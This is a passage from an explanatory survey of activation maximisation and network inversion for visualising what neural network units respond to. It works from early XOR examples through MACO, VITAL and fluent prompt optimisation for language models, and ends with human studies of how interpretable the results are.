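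Several spellings can produce the same sound, so the program's answer depended on what other information it was given. When Williams fixed the outer letters as "c" and "r" and asked for the vowel sound that "car" and "con" share, the program filled in "a". With "c" and "n", it filled in "o". In other experiments, the program received the sounds one at a time and started each new search from the letters it had found so far. For both "won" and "was", the best spelling after two sounds was "wos". After the third sound, the program found the correct vowel in each case.

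Williams pointed out that inversion problems are generally underdetermined, meaning that many inputs give the same output. One therefore has to look for an input that meets several requirements at once, or for the one nearest to a given starting point. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, also reported that the answer was not unique and depended on the starting point. Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, wrote that Linden and Kindermann had independently rediscovered Williams's algorithm. Lu and colleagues called its results "random inversions" because the user has little control over which of the possible inputs it finds. Their own method lets the user add a second criterion, such as closeness to a reference point.

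Inversion stops when the output is close enough to its target, whereas activation maximisation has no target and keeps changing the input to increase the unit's activation. The target makes inversion useful for examining borderline cases. *Re: Network Inversion* (Linden, 1992), a newsgroup post with a short history of the method, also describes inversion as a way to generate counterexamples very near the class boundaries, which a person can label correctly and add to the training data. For the XOR network, a target of 0.5 leads to inputs on the two edges of the class-1 strip, where a + b is 0.5 or 1.5.

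### Experiments on deeper units

Erhan and colleagues wanted to know what units in the second and third hidden layers respond to. They trained two kinds of network without labels:

- A deep belief net is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines, a simpler relative of the Boltzmann machines described earlier. Each one learns to model the activations of the layer below, and the finished stack can generate new examples.
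- A stacked denoising autoencoder also learns layer by layer, but each layer learns to reconstruct its input from a corrupted copy.

One dataset had 2.5 million handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, made by distorting MNIST images. The other had 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 × 12 pixels. Erhan and colleagues set ρ to the average length of the examples in each dataset. They did not restrict pixel values to the range of real images, because keeping pixel values between 0 and 1 for the digit images gave worse results.

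The maximising images for third-layer units trained on digits sometimes looked like incomplete or invented digits. On natural images, those for the second layer of the deep belief net showed striped patterns and edges, and the autoencoder had corner detectors in its second and third layers. The deep belief net's first-layer weights looked much less orderly, and Erhan and colleagues remarked that they might have dismissed the network as a bad model if they had drawn only those weights.

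They ran the search from nine random starts per unit and kept the result with the highest activation. They expected different starts to lead to different patterns, because a third-layer unit's activation is a complicated function of the input and could have many peaks. But most starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. They wrote that either they had been consistently lucky or these units have a single dominant peak.

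The nine starting images were fairly similar. Every pixel was positive, so two such images typically make an angle of only about 41 degrees, while two directions chosen at random from the whole input space would be almost at right angles. The searches therefore all began in the same part of that space. This can't fully explain why they arrived at the same pattern, though, because the searches no longer agreed when Erhan and colleagues tried patches of 20 × 20 pixels. They suspected that digits and small patches were simple enough for the method to work, and that larger images might not have such a simple summary.

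A pattern that excites one unit might also excite many others, and would then reveal little about the first. To check this, Erhan and colleagues fed each unit's pattern back into the network and recorded the activations of the other units, adjusting for units that were active for very many patterns. Most patterns were fairly specific to their unit. The two hidden units of the XOR network would fail this test because they have the same pattern.

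The objective does not require the pattern to be specific to one unit, however. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of two similar antelopes, the hartebeest and the impala. An image that maximises the "hartebeest" output is likely to excite the "impala" output strongly too, and may excite it even more.

### Sampling and combining filters

Erhan and colleagues compared activation maximisation with two other ways to picture a unit. One works only for networks that can generate examples, such as the deep belief net. The program holds the chosen unit at 1, lets the rest of its layer and the layer below settle into likely combinations, and passes the result down to the pixels. Repeating this gives a set of images that the network tends to generate when the unit is on.

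These samples looked much more like real digits than the maximising images did, which looked more like parts of digits. For a unit trained on digits, the samples usually formed one or two groups, so their average looked like a digit or like two digits on top of each other. Erhan and colleagues thought the maximising images might represent the unit more accurately, because many other units also contribute to a sampled image.

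Bayes' rule helps explain the difference. Sampling draws images according to p(x | h = 1), the probability of image x given that the unit is on. Activation maximisation looks for the image with the highest p(h = 1 | x), the probability that the unit is on given x. The two are related by

p(h = 1 | x) = p(x | h = 1) × p(h = 1) / p(x)

Dividing by p(x) favours images that are rare in general, so a maximising image can be very unlike the training data. Maximisation and sample averaging agree if the samples cluster closely enough around one image. If the samples form two groups, as they did for some digit units, their average may not resemble either group.

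The other alternative came from Honglak Lee and colleagues, who had used it to find corner detectors in the second layer of a similar network. It uses the expanded weights described earlier, but only for the strongest connections. If a second-layer unit has weight v_j from first-layer unit j, whose incoming weights (its filter) are w_j, the picture is the sum of v_j × w_j over those connections. Erhan and colleagues kept 100 filters, a number they chose by eye.

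The combined picture, the sum of v_j × w_j, is quick to compute but ignores the nonlinear functions between the layers. The gradient of the second-layer unit's total input is the sum of v_j × h_j × (1 − h_j) × w_j, where h_j is the activation of first-layer unit j. The two sums point in the same direction only if the extra factor h_j × (1 − h_j) is about the same for every unit. This factor is close to zero for units that are fully on or fully off, so they contribute almost nothing to the gradient even though they still contribute to the combined picture.

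The combined filters were less sharp and showed only parts of the patterns that activation maximisation found. Erhan and colleagues preferred activation maximisation but admitted they had no objective measure for comparing the pictures.

### From single units to whole classes

Activation maximisation soon worked on much larger images. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos, each 200 × 200 pixels. They then tested every unit on 37,000 images to find the best face detector. The best unit distinguished faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face".

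Le and colleagues searched for the input of length 1 that excited this unit most and found an image that looked like a face. They had picked the unit for its response to photographs of faces, so the synthesised image was a partly independent check. They cautioned that such a search can get stuck at an input that is better only than its close neighbours, while noise can make a list of top dataset examples misleading. One image of one unit also doesn't show whether each unit in this network had a single peak, as Erhan and colleagues had found for smaller images.

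To find their face detector, Le and colleagues needed a labelled test set. In a network trained with labels, each class already has its own output unit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this to make an image for any of the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection. Their network was similar to AlexNet. For an image I and class c, they maximised

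S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c is the score of the class and λ sets the strength of a penalty on the image's length. The penalty replaces the fixed length. They had subtracted the average training image from all the inputs before training, so an image of zeros stood for that average. The search started there, and the penalty pulled the image back towards it. At the end they added the average back to get a picture.

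The resulting class images were recognisable, though a single image often combined several aspects of a class. For a first-layer unit, the input that maximises this objective is again a rescaled copy of the weights and does not depend on the bias, since w · x + c − λ‖x‖² is largest at x = w/(2λ).

### Scores before and after the softmax

The score S_c is the output unit's value before the softmax, the function that turns all the scores into probabilities:

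P_c = exp(S_c) / (exp(S_1) + … + exp(S_n))

Simonyan and colleagues maximised the score of class c rather than its probability, P_c, because P_c can rise without any new evidence for c. If three classes each have a score of 2, each has a probability of 1/3. Lowering the other two scores to −3 raises P_c to about 99%, although the score of c is still 2. Maximising P_c could therefore produce an image that shows the absence of the other classes instead of the presence of c. When they tried it, the images were less clear, which they took as support for this explanation.

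*Feature Visualization* (2017) also reports better images from scores, but suggests another possible reason, which is that the softmax may make the search harder. Nguyen and colleagues show that the gradient of P_c has P_c itself as a factor. With 1,000 equally likely classes, this factor is 0.001 at the start, so the image barely changes. Maximising the logarithm of P_c removes the factor while still taking the other classes into account.

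If using the logarithm fixed the images, the problem would have been the size of the gradient, not the other classes. Nguyen and colleagues report that the logarithm works well, but *Feature Visualization* found an equivalent trick no better than using the raw probabilities. The difference may come from the image generator that Nguyen and colleagues used to keep their images realistic, because *Feature Visualization* notes that probabilities also become usable with such strong constraints. Taking the other classes into account can even help someone who wants to know what distinguishes a hartebeest from an impala.

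### The two maxima of the XOR output

The output unit of the XOR network is the smallest example of a unit with more than one maximiser. Its activation depends only on a + b and is highest when a + b = 1. The only inputs of length 1 that satisfy this are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

The starting point determines which maximum the search finds. From (0.6, 0.8), for example, the gradient of the total input to y is about −42 for both a and b, because h2 is beginning to turn on. With a step size of 0.005, the input moves to (0.39, 0.59), and rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.55, 0.83). This raises the total input to y from 7.6 to 8.2. Further steps move the input towards (0, 1), where the total input is about 10. A search that starts from (0.8, 0.6) moves towards (1, 0) instead.

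One run therefore finds only one of the two maxima. A reader who saw only (1, 0) would conclude that the unit detects "a but not b". Nine random starts would almost certainly find both maxima, since all nine would end at the same one only once in 256 tries. But keeping only the best of the nine, as Erhan and colleagues did, would again leave just one. Larger networks also have units like this, and *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes ways to show the different kinds of input that excite them.

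That the two maximisers are also two of the four XOR inputs is partly luck. The inputs with a + b = 1 form a line, and the limit on length picks out points on it. Other choices give different answers for the same unit:

| method | result for the output unit |
|---|---|
| fixed length 1 | (1, 0) or (0, 1) |
| fixed length 0.85, the average of the four XOR inputs | (0.84, 0.16) or (0.16, 0.84) |
| fixed length 1.41, the length of (1, 1) | (1.37, −0.37) or (−0.37, 1.37) |
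| length penalty with λ = 0.5, starting from (0, 0) | (0.42, 0.42) |
| inversion with target 1, starting from (0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.3) |
| average of the XOR inputs that turn the unit on | (0.5, 0.5) |
| combined filters | (0, 0) |

All of these inputs turn y on except the last. The combined filters cancel, as the signed sum of the weights did. The penalty is smaller for shorter inputs, so the search ends where a and b are equal, near the middle of the line but slightly short of it. Inversion stops at once because y is already 0.9995 at (0.3, 0.3). The University of Stuttgart's *The Algorithm* (1995) describes the Stuttgart simulator's inversion tool as giving all the inputs the same starting value. In the XOR network, a and b would then stay equal throughout the search, so this tool could never find (1, 0) or (0, 1).

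Even finding both maxima does not show that y stays the same along the whole line between them. Stanford University's *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks* presents a method for finding directions in which the activation barely changes. It starts from a unit's maximising image and calculates which small changes reduce the activation least. For one unit whose maximising image was a striped edge pattern, these changes were shifting, rotating and resizing the pattern. Units with random weights sometimes had similar striped maximising images, but the changes that reduced their activation least were usually messy. A tidy maximising image is therefore not enough to show that a unit has learned anything.

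## Making maximising inputs readable

Erhan and colleagues got recognisable patterns using small images and networks with three hidden layers. On a deep image classifier, the same search mostly produces noise. *Feature Visualization* reports that the image fills with high-frequency patterns, in which brightness or colour changes sharply from one pixel to the next. These patterns activate the chosen unit strongly but don't resemble anything recognisable. A longer search reveals some of what the unit detects, but the noise still dominates, even with a better step size.

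### Where the noise comes from

Some of the noise comes from how the gradient is calculated at the pixels. AlexNet's first convolutional layer has a stride of 4, which means it moves its 11-pixel-wide grids of weights four pixels at a time. Along a row, three of every four pixels therefore lie under three positions of the grid, and the fourth lies under only two. In two dimensions, a pixel lies under nine, six or four positions. Back-propagation adds up a contribution from each position, so the gradient has a pattern that repeats every four pixels, whatever the unit responds to. Pooling has a similar effect when a layer keeps only the largest value in each small area, because the other values get a gradient of zero. Each strided or pooling layer adds its own checkerboard, so the problem tends to grow with depth.

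Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, found some support for this in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, where early convolutional layers gave clear pictures without a regulariser. The gradient's shorter route may explain the clarity, but early units also respond to simpler patterns, which could explain it too.

The noise does excite the unit, so an uneven gradient can't fully explain it. Small effects can add up over many pixels. Suppose a unit's total input changes at a rate of 0.01 with each of the 150,528 numbers in an AlexNet input, upwards for some and downwards for others. If the numbers run from 0 to 1, moving each by just 0.01 in the right direction raises the total input by about 15.

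Adversarial examples seem to exploit the same sensitivity. These are images that fool a classifier, often through changes too faint to see. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, review several ways to make them. One is genetic programming, which repeatedly edits an image to raise the score of a chosen class. It produced images that a classifier assigned to the class even though they looked nothing like it. The method used no gradient, so checkerboards cannot have caused this. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* uses activation maximisation to make adversarial examples.

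Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that training leaves a classifier's behaviour essentially unspecified on anything but natural images, so they restrict the search to images that look natural. No formula defines such images exactly, and researchers use approximate definitions instead.

### Penalising noise directly

One substitute is total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. The search maximises the activation h(x) minus a penalty λR(x), where

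R(x) = Σ [(x(v, u+1) − x(v, u))² + (x(v+1, u) − x(v, u))²]^(β/2)

The sum runs over every row v, column u and colour. A larger exponent β penalises sharp changes more heavily relative to gradual ones. Along a single row, a rise from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty when β = 1, whether it happens in one step or in ten steps of 0.1. When β = 2, the single step still adds 1, but the ten small steps add only 0.1 in total. Mahendran and Vedaldi found isolated spikes in their images with β = 1. Raising β to 1.5 or 2 removed the spikes but made the images blurrier.

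They also penalised large pixel values and set a hard limit on them, for the same reason that Erhan and colleagues fixed the input's length. The hard limit alone left many pixels stuck at the limit.

Deeper layers needed relatively stronger regularisation. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed images from AlexNet's activations, they kept the regulariser fixed but lowered the weight on matching the activations from 300 for early layers to 1 for the last ones. The regulariser therefore affects pictures of deep layers more than pictures of early ones.

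Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect to penalising total variation, because it implicitly penalises higher frequencies more. Both methods weaken real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which blurs an image but preserves its edges, reduces this problem a little.

The XOR network can show the effect of such a penalty if a and b stand for two neighbouring pixels, whose total variation is |a − b|. The output unit y reaches its maximum everywhere on the line a + b = 1, so only the penalty makes the search settle on the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), where the total variation is zero.

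### Random shifts, rotations and scaling

Another way to suppress noise is to change the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small changes can grow. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps, each with these changes:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
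5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

Random shifts counteract the checkerboard. If the image moves by 0 to 3 pixels in each direction, each pixel falls equally often on every position in AlexNet's four-pixel pattern, so the uneven coverage averages out. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the shifts gave larger and crisper structures for AlexNet's "tree frog" unit.

These methods are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) combines a penalty on pixel values, total variation and random transformations to visualise features from a sparse autoencoder. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses the approach from *Feature Visualization* to visualise directions that represent concepts such as "boat" or "horse", because plain optimisation often produced high-frequency artefacts.

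### Searching in Fourier coordinates

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency, a magnitude and a phase, which says where its crests lie. In natural images, slow waves are much stronger than fast ones. *Feature Visualization* therefore searches over rescaled wave coefficients z instead of pixels. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the image as

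x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

where F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels and w multiplies each coefficient by a fixed number, larger for slower waves. In plain gradient ascent on z, the speed at which each wave in x changes is proportional to the square of its number in w.

With two pixels, the Fourier transform consists of their sum and their difference. If w is 1 for a + b and 0.1 for a − b, the search moves a hundred times more slowly along the difference than along the sum for the same slope. This changes nothing important for the XOR output unit, since y depends only on the sum.

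Colours need similar treatment, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel in a natural image tend to rise and fall together. *Feature Visualization* measures these correlations in the training images and searches over uncorrelated combinations of the three values.

Changing coordinates does not move the maxima, but it can change which one the search reaches. It is unclear whether the change mainly speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. The images in *Feature Visualization* kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so the search had not finished. But the new coordinates still seemed to reduce the noise when every other regulariser was switched off.

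### Learned generators and what they hide

Penalties and random shifts use only rough knowledge of natural images. A second network can learn much more from examples. In 2016, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic image. The search works like this:

1. Train the generator on real images, then fix its weights.
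2. Start from some code z and generate the image G(z).
3. Feed the image into the network under study and record the activation h(G(z)).
4. Back-propagate through both networks to find how the activation changes with z.
5. Change z to raise the activation, and repeat from step 2.

The program can now make only images the generator can produce, which rules out most noise. According to *Feature Visualization*, learned models like this give the most photorealistic results, but may make it unclear which parts of the image come from the network under study and which from the learned model.

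Restricting the search to realistic inputs can hide differences between networks. A generator for the XOR network might produce only the four XOR inputs. The search would then return (0, 1) or (1, 0), both for the original network and for the one that solves XOR in a different way, even though the two networks give opposite answers at (0.5, 0.5). A weak total variation penalty would reveal the difference, because the search would return (0.5, 0.5) for the original network and two unequal values for the other, which stays off whenever a and b are equal.

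Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain why even a simple penalty mixes something of its own into the picture. The image that maximises h(x) − λR(x) is also the most probable image under a distribution proportional to

exp(h(x)) × exp(−λR(x))

The second factor is an assumption about which images are likely. If it is based on total variation, it favours smooth images, so smoothness in the result may come entirely from this assumption rather than from the unit.

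Zhou and colleagues also tested how much a second source of guidance can change a picture. They generated images that excited one feature of the image model DINOv3 while matching a fixed text, as scored by CLIP, a model that compares images with captions. Across four images, the text score rose from 4 to 41 and the content changed greatly, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. Very different pictures can therefore excite a feature about equally, and here the text determined which one appeared.

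*DEXTER* (2025) keeps Stable Diffusion's weights fixed and learns a text prompt that steers it towards images that excite a chosen unit. Zhou and colleagues argue that such methods can miss features that are hard to put into words.

### Showing several kinds of input

Realistic or not, one image shows only one kind of input that excites a unit. *Feature Visualization* makes several at once and adds a diversity term that rewards differences between them. For each image, the program computes a table G for one layer of the network:

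G(i, j) = Σ over positions of (activation of channel i) × (activation of channel j)

A channel is the set of units that apply the same grid of weights across the image. G records which channels are active together but not where, so moving an object does not count as a difference. The diversity term is

C = −Σ over pairs a ≠ b of cos(G_a, G_b)

where the cosine is 1 if two tables are proportional. The search maximises C together with the activations.

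For one unit in InceptionV1, the ordinary search gave an image with eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, but all the diverse images had a fur texture. Dataset examples broadly confirmed this pattern and included a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars.

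The diversity term can also create meaningless differences. *Feature Visualization* mentions unrelated eyes appearing in some pictures. In the XOR network, a simpler version that penalises the cosine between two inputs would produce both (1, 0) and (0, 1) if a and b must stay between 0 and 1. Without these limits, (2, −1) and (−1, 2) excite the output unit just as much and have a cosine of −0.8 instead of 0, so the term would keep pushing the two inputs further apart, far from the data.

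Other methods take the variety from real images. Wei and colleagues clustered the activations that training images produced, then searched for an image to match the centre of each cluster. In their work on multifaceted visualisation, Nguyen and colleagues started separate searches from different kinds of real image. According to *Feature Visualization*, this had limited success.

Clustering separates natural groups better than a general reward for difference, but the result depends on whether the inputs or the hidden activations are clustered. The XOR inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) are far apart in the input plane but produce the same hidden activations. Clustering those activations would put both inputs in one group, and activation maximisation starting from the group's average input, (0.5, 0.5), would find neither of them.

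### Fixing the frequencies: MACO

The Fourier method worked well on older networks but not on deeper ones. Fel and colleagues used it to make images for every class of a vision transformer, a network that treats patches of an image much as a language model treats tokens. On average, the images had much more energy in high frequencies than natural photographs do. Fel and colleagues did not see this in older networks such as VGG. Adding more random transformations did not solve the problem.

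Their method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), removes the search's freedom to add high frequencies:

1. Compute the average magnitude r of each wave over many natural images.
2. Fix the magnitudes at r, and let only the phases φ vary.
3. Build the image x = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ)).
4. Crop a random part of it, about 25% of the image on average, and add a little random noise.
5. Change φ to raise the activation, and repeat from step 3.

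Fel and colleagues chose to optimise the phases because people recognise objects mainly by phase, not magnitude. The constraint halves the number of values to search over and needs no penalty strength λ.

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method on two vision transformers and a ResNet, a deep convolutional network. In the network's intermediate layers, MACO's class images were closer to real images of the class. Six other classifiers also recognised MACO's images more often. For the ResNet, these classifiers assigned 82% to 97% of MACO's images to the intended class, compared with 20% to 64% for the Fourier method. This shows that MACO's images were not just noise peculiar to one network. But an image that showed unusual behaviour in that network would do badly on the same test, and Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing such behaviour may require images unlike natural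 ones.

Removing parts of MACO shows the trade-off between readability and activation. On one transformer, the class score averaged 5.12 with the full method, 8.18 without the random crops, and 11.7 without the crops or the added noise. The images became less like real ones at each step, so the readable image activates the unit well below its maximum.

Average magnitudes may also match no real image. Over the four XOR inputs, the average size of a + b is 1 and that of a − b is 0.5. With two pixels, phase determines only the signs of a + b and a − b, so MACO would have four candidates. The output unit would respond most strongly to (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), neither of which is an XOR input. In the network that works on another principle, all four candidates would give the same activation, 0.5, so MACO could not rank them.

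### Matching activations instead of maximising: VITAL

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) report that MACO and the Fourier method still produce repetitive patterns on modern networks. Their own method searches for an image whose activations have the same distribution as those of real reference images, rather than one that maximises a unit. The references for a class are random images of that class, and those for a hidden unit are the image patches that activate it most.

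The comparison sorts each channel's activations in the image and in the references, then takes the mean squared difference between the sorted lists. Suppose a channel's values at four positions are 5, 1, 0 and 0 in the references. An image with values of 0, 0, 5 and 1 matches perfectly because sorting discards position. An image that repeats the pattern three times, with values of 5, 5, 5 and 0, has a mean squared difference of 10.25. VITAL therefore penalises the repetition that an ordinary search would reward.

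For hidden units, VITAL also multiplies each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the chosen unit. Without this weighting, grass that surrounds animals in the reference images could appear in the picture of a unit that responds to beaks. Penalties on total variation and pixel values remove the remaining noise.

Görgün and colleagues used CLIP to classify each image. The table shows the percentage of images for which its top prediction was correct. The photographs are those the network under study had classified correctly, so their scores vary by network. DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses activation statistics.

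| network | photographs | VITAL | DeepInversion | MACO | Fourier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.1 | 66.6 | 29.9 | 12.9 | 6.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 70.6 | 58.7 | 10.0 | 9.3 | 4.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 65.7 | 63.5 | | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| ViT-L-16 (transformer) | 64.8 | 68.2 | | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L-32 (transformer) | 65.8 | 56.0 | | 17.5 | 10.3 |

The networks themselves assigned 90% to 100% of VITAL's images to the right class, but only 9% to 66% of MACO's. The MACO result is hard to reconcile with the high recognition rates that Fel and colleagues reported for the method. The two groups used different networks and image sizes (224 pixels wide for Görgün and colleagues, 512 for Fel and colleagues), so MACO's success may depend heavily on the set-up.

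VITAL's images are clearly more recognisable, but not necessarily better evidence about the network. Real images of a class help determine the result, so its resemblance to the class comes partly from those images. If most photographs of a class share a background, that background can appear in the result even if the network ignores it. The relevance estimates address this problem for hidden units, but their reliability depends on the method that produces them.

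### Sampling and starting images

Zhou and colleagues propose drawing a range of images instead of finding one maximum. If p(x) is the distribution of natural images and s(x) is the activation of the chosen feature, they draw from

q(x) = p(x) exp(β s(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β favours stronger activations. Among all distributions with the same mean activation, this one stays closest to p(x), as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With the four XOR inputs equally likely and β = 2, the output unit would give (0, 1) and (1, 0) 44% of the time each, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) 6% each. Both kinds of input appear without a diversity term.

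To draw such images, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the program estimates the finished image and shifts it to raise the feature's activation. For 100 random features of DINOv3, the images scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.42 for MACO at similar activations. Since a diffusion model learns to make good-looking images, it would probably score well for any feature. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. It is also slower and needs more memory.

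Even the starting image can act as a constraint. Szokalski and Modrzejewski applied activation maximisation to features inside Stable Diffusion. Searches that started from random noise produced only noise for every feature they tested. They got clear pictures by starting from an image that the model had generated with the chosen feature artificially increased. When the increase was small, one starting image contained a house-like shape, but the same shape appeared for unrelated features, so it came from the random seed.

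The starting images do not explain all their results. For one feature, the search produced diagonal strokes every time, although the starting images had no consistent diagonal structure and the dataset examples had no obvious subject in common. When the researchers looked at the dataset examples again, they saw that all were composed along the same diagonal. They judged the pictures by eye and studied only one layer, so it is not clear how often the method works this well.

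### Maximising inputs for language models

A program can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't change the token "dog" gradually into the token "cat". It can gradually change a token's embedding, the list of numbers that a language model turns the token into. However, the result usually matches no real token, and replacing it with the nearest one can lose most of the activation.

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, search over real tokens instead. They maximise

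L(t) = f(t) − λ × (average cross-entropy of the prompt t)

where f(t) is the activation of the chosen unit. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. It is low for predictable text and high for gibberish, so λ sets how fluent the prompt has to be. No single value suits every unit. Their algorithm, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), therefore uses several at once:

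1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, and choose eight values of λ from 0.1 to 10.
2. For each prompt, use back-propagation to estimate how L would change with each possible token at each position.
3. Keep the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
4. Make 32 variants of each prompt by replacing one token at random with a promising one.
5. Run all 256 variants through the model, and keep the best for each λ.
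6. Repeat from step 2, 300 times in total. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one prompt to escape dead ends.

Step 5 is necessary because the gradient describes the effect of small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. The XOR network has the same problem if its inputs can only be 0 or 1. At (0, 0), the gradient predicts that changing input a to 1 will raise the total input to y by about 0.02, but the real increase is about 20.

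Changing one token at a time can also trap the search. From (0, 1), changing either input alone turns y off, so the search cannot reach (1, 0), which is just as good. Thompson and colleagues describe the same difficulty with words made of two tokens. In 60 runs on one unit, the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2.

That unit, in the language model Pythia-12B, responds to phrases that introduce examples. Some of the prompts that EPO found show the trade-off:

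| end of the prompt | cross-entropy | activation |
|---|---|---|
| "so for example" | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| "for EX'd example" | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| "%). example," | 8.16 | 10.16 |

Twelve-token passages in the model's training text have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Thompson and colleagues count anything below 6 as reasonably normal text. At a cross-entropy of about 4, EPO's prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best dataset examples from 500 million tokens. EPO's prompts also showed that the unit responds to the misspelling "exmaple" and to the Spanish "ejemplo". But many unrelated prompts gave activations of up to 5, so the maximising prompts do not describe the unit's whole behaviour.

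For random directions in the model's residual stream, EPO reached the highest values when fluency did not matter. When Thompson and colleagues allowed only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the best passages from a search through 100 million tokens of real text did slightly better than EPO.

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tried to get EPO out of dead ends by making larger changes to its prompts. In one version, GPT-4o proposes new prompts every 50 rounds, based on those found so far. Every 15 rounds, the other version keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations and some random others, and a gap-filling language model rewrites the rest.

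Graham and colleagues tested these methods on 205 sparse-autoencoder features, counting only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The gap-filling version gave a higher activation than standard EPO for 60% of features and a lower one for 37%. It gave a higher activation than the strongest dataset examples for 97%. The upper limit of 9 is generous. A low cross-entropy does not guarantee good text either, because repeating a word also makes it predictable, so they set the lower limit to exclude most such repetition. On a sample of prompts, people's ratings of fluency agreed closely with the cross-entropy measure.

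The prompts sometimes showed that an existing description of a feature was inaccurate. The dataset examples for one feature suggested that it responds mainly to recent celebrities, but EPO got stronger activations with famous people from the past. Another feature had a misleading automatic description and turned out to respond mostly to the number "1". When GPT-4o was given that description and the dataset examples, it wrote prompts that barely activated the feature.

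## Testing what maximising inputs tell people

A person can recognise the subject of a maximising image and still be unable to predict what else excites the unit. Researchers have tested how much people learn from such images by asking them to predict a unit's response to photographs.

There was reason to expect synthetic images to do well because, according to *Feature Visualization*, optimisation separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. In photographs, a dog's eyes nearly always appear with the rest of its face, so the photographs that activate a unit most strongly may not show whether it responds to the eyes or the face. If the eyes alone are enough, an image optimised from noise need not include the rest of the face.

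### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. Each trial was about one channel of InceptionV1, and in the main version it went like this:

1. The participant saw nine reference images that excite the channel strongly and nine that excite it as little as possible.
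2. Between them were two photographs, one from the strongest end of the channel's range and one from the weakest.
3. The participant chose the photograph that they thought excited the channel more, and rated their confidence from 1 to 3.
4. The program then showed the correct answer.

The reference images were either synthetic images or real photographs. Borowski and colleagues had intended the photographs only as a simple baseline, but people did better with them. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second, where the researchers also tested fewer reference images.

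| reference images | correct with synthetic images | correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| one strongest, second experiment | 64% | 73% |

Guessing gives 50%, and people without any reference images scored close to that. If a person knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest, the score is k + (1 − k)/2. On that assumption, a score of 82% means the person knew the answer 64% of the time, and 92% means 84%. In the first experiment, people were also more confident with photographs and gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

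One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as references because the images to be judged are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the main purpose of such explanations is to understand how units respond to natural inputs. This reply works for that purpose, but it leaves open whether synthetic images are better for predicting responses to unusual inputs.

In these experiments, people with experience of such networks did no better than laypeople, so a lack of training does not explain the low scores for synthetic images. Channels that *Feature Visualization* had presented as easy to interpret scored only slightly higher than randomly chosen ones. The difference was not statistically significant, although with so few participants the experiments could have missed a modest effect.

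### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

People can choose between two whole photographs without knowing which part of a photograph matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore tested the claim about causes more directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered in a plain colour. They placed the square where it reduced the unit's activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more.

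The experiment had 323 participants from a crowdsourcing site, plus two of the researchers as experts. Each crowd participant saw one of five kinds of reference:

- nine synthetic images
- nine photographs
- five photographs and four synthetic images
- nine photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch
- no references.

People scored 67% with synthetic images and 60% with no references. The other three kinds of reference gave 66% to 67%, so synthetic images had no advantage over photographs, and showing both together didn't improve scores further. The two experts did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowd.

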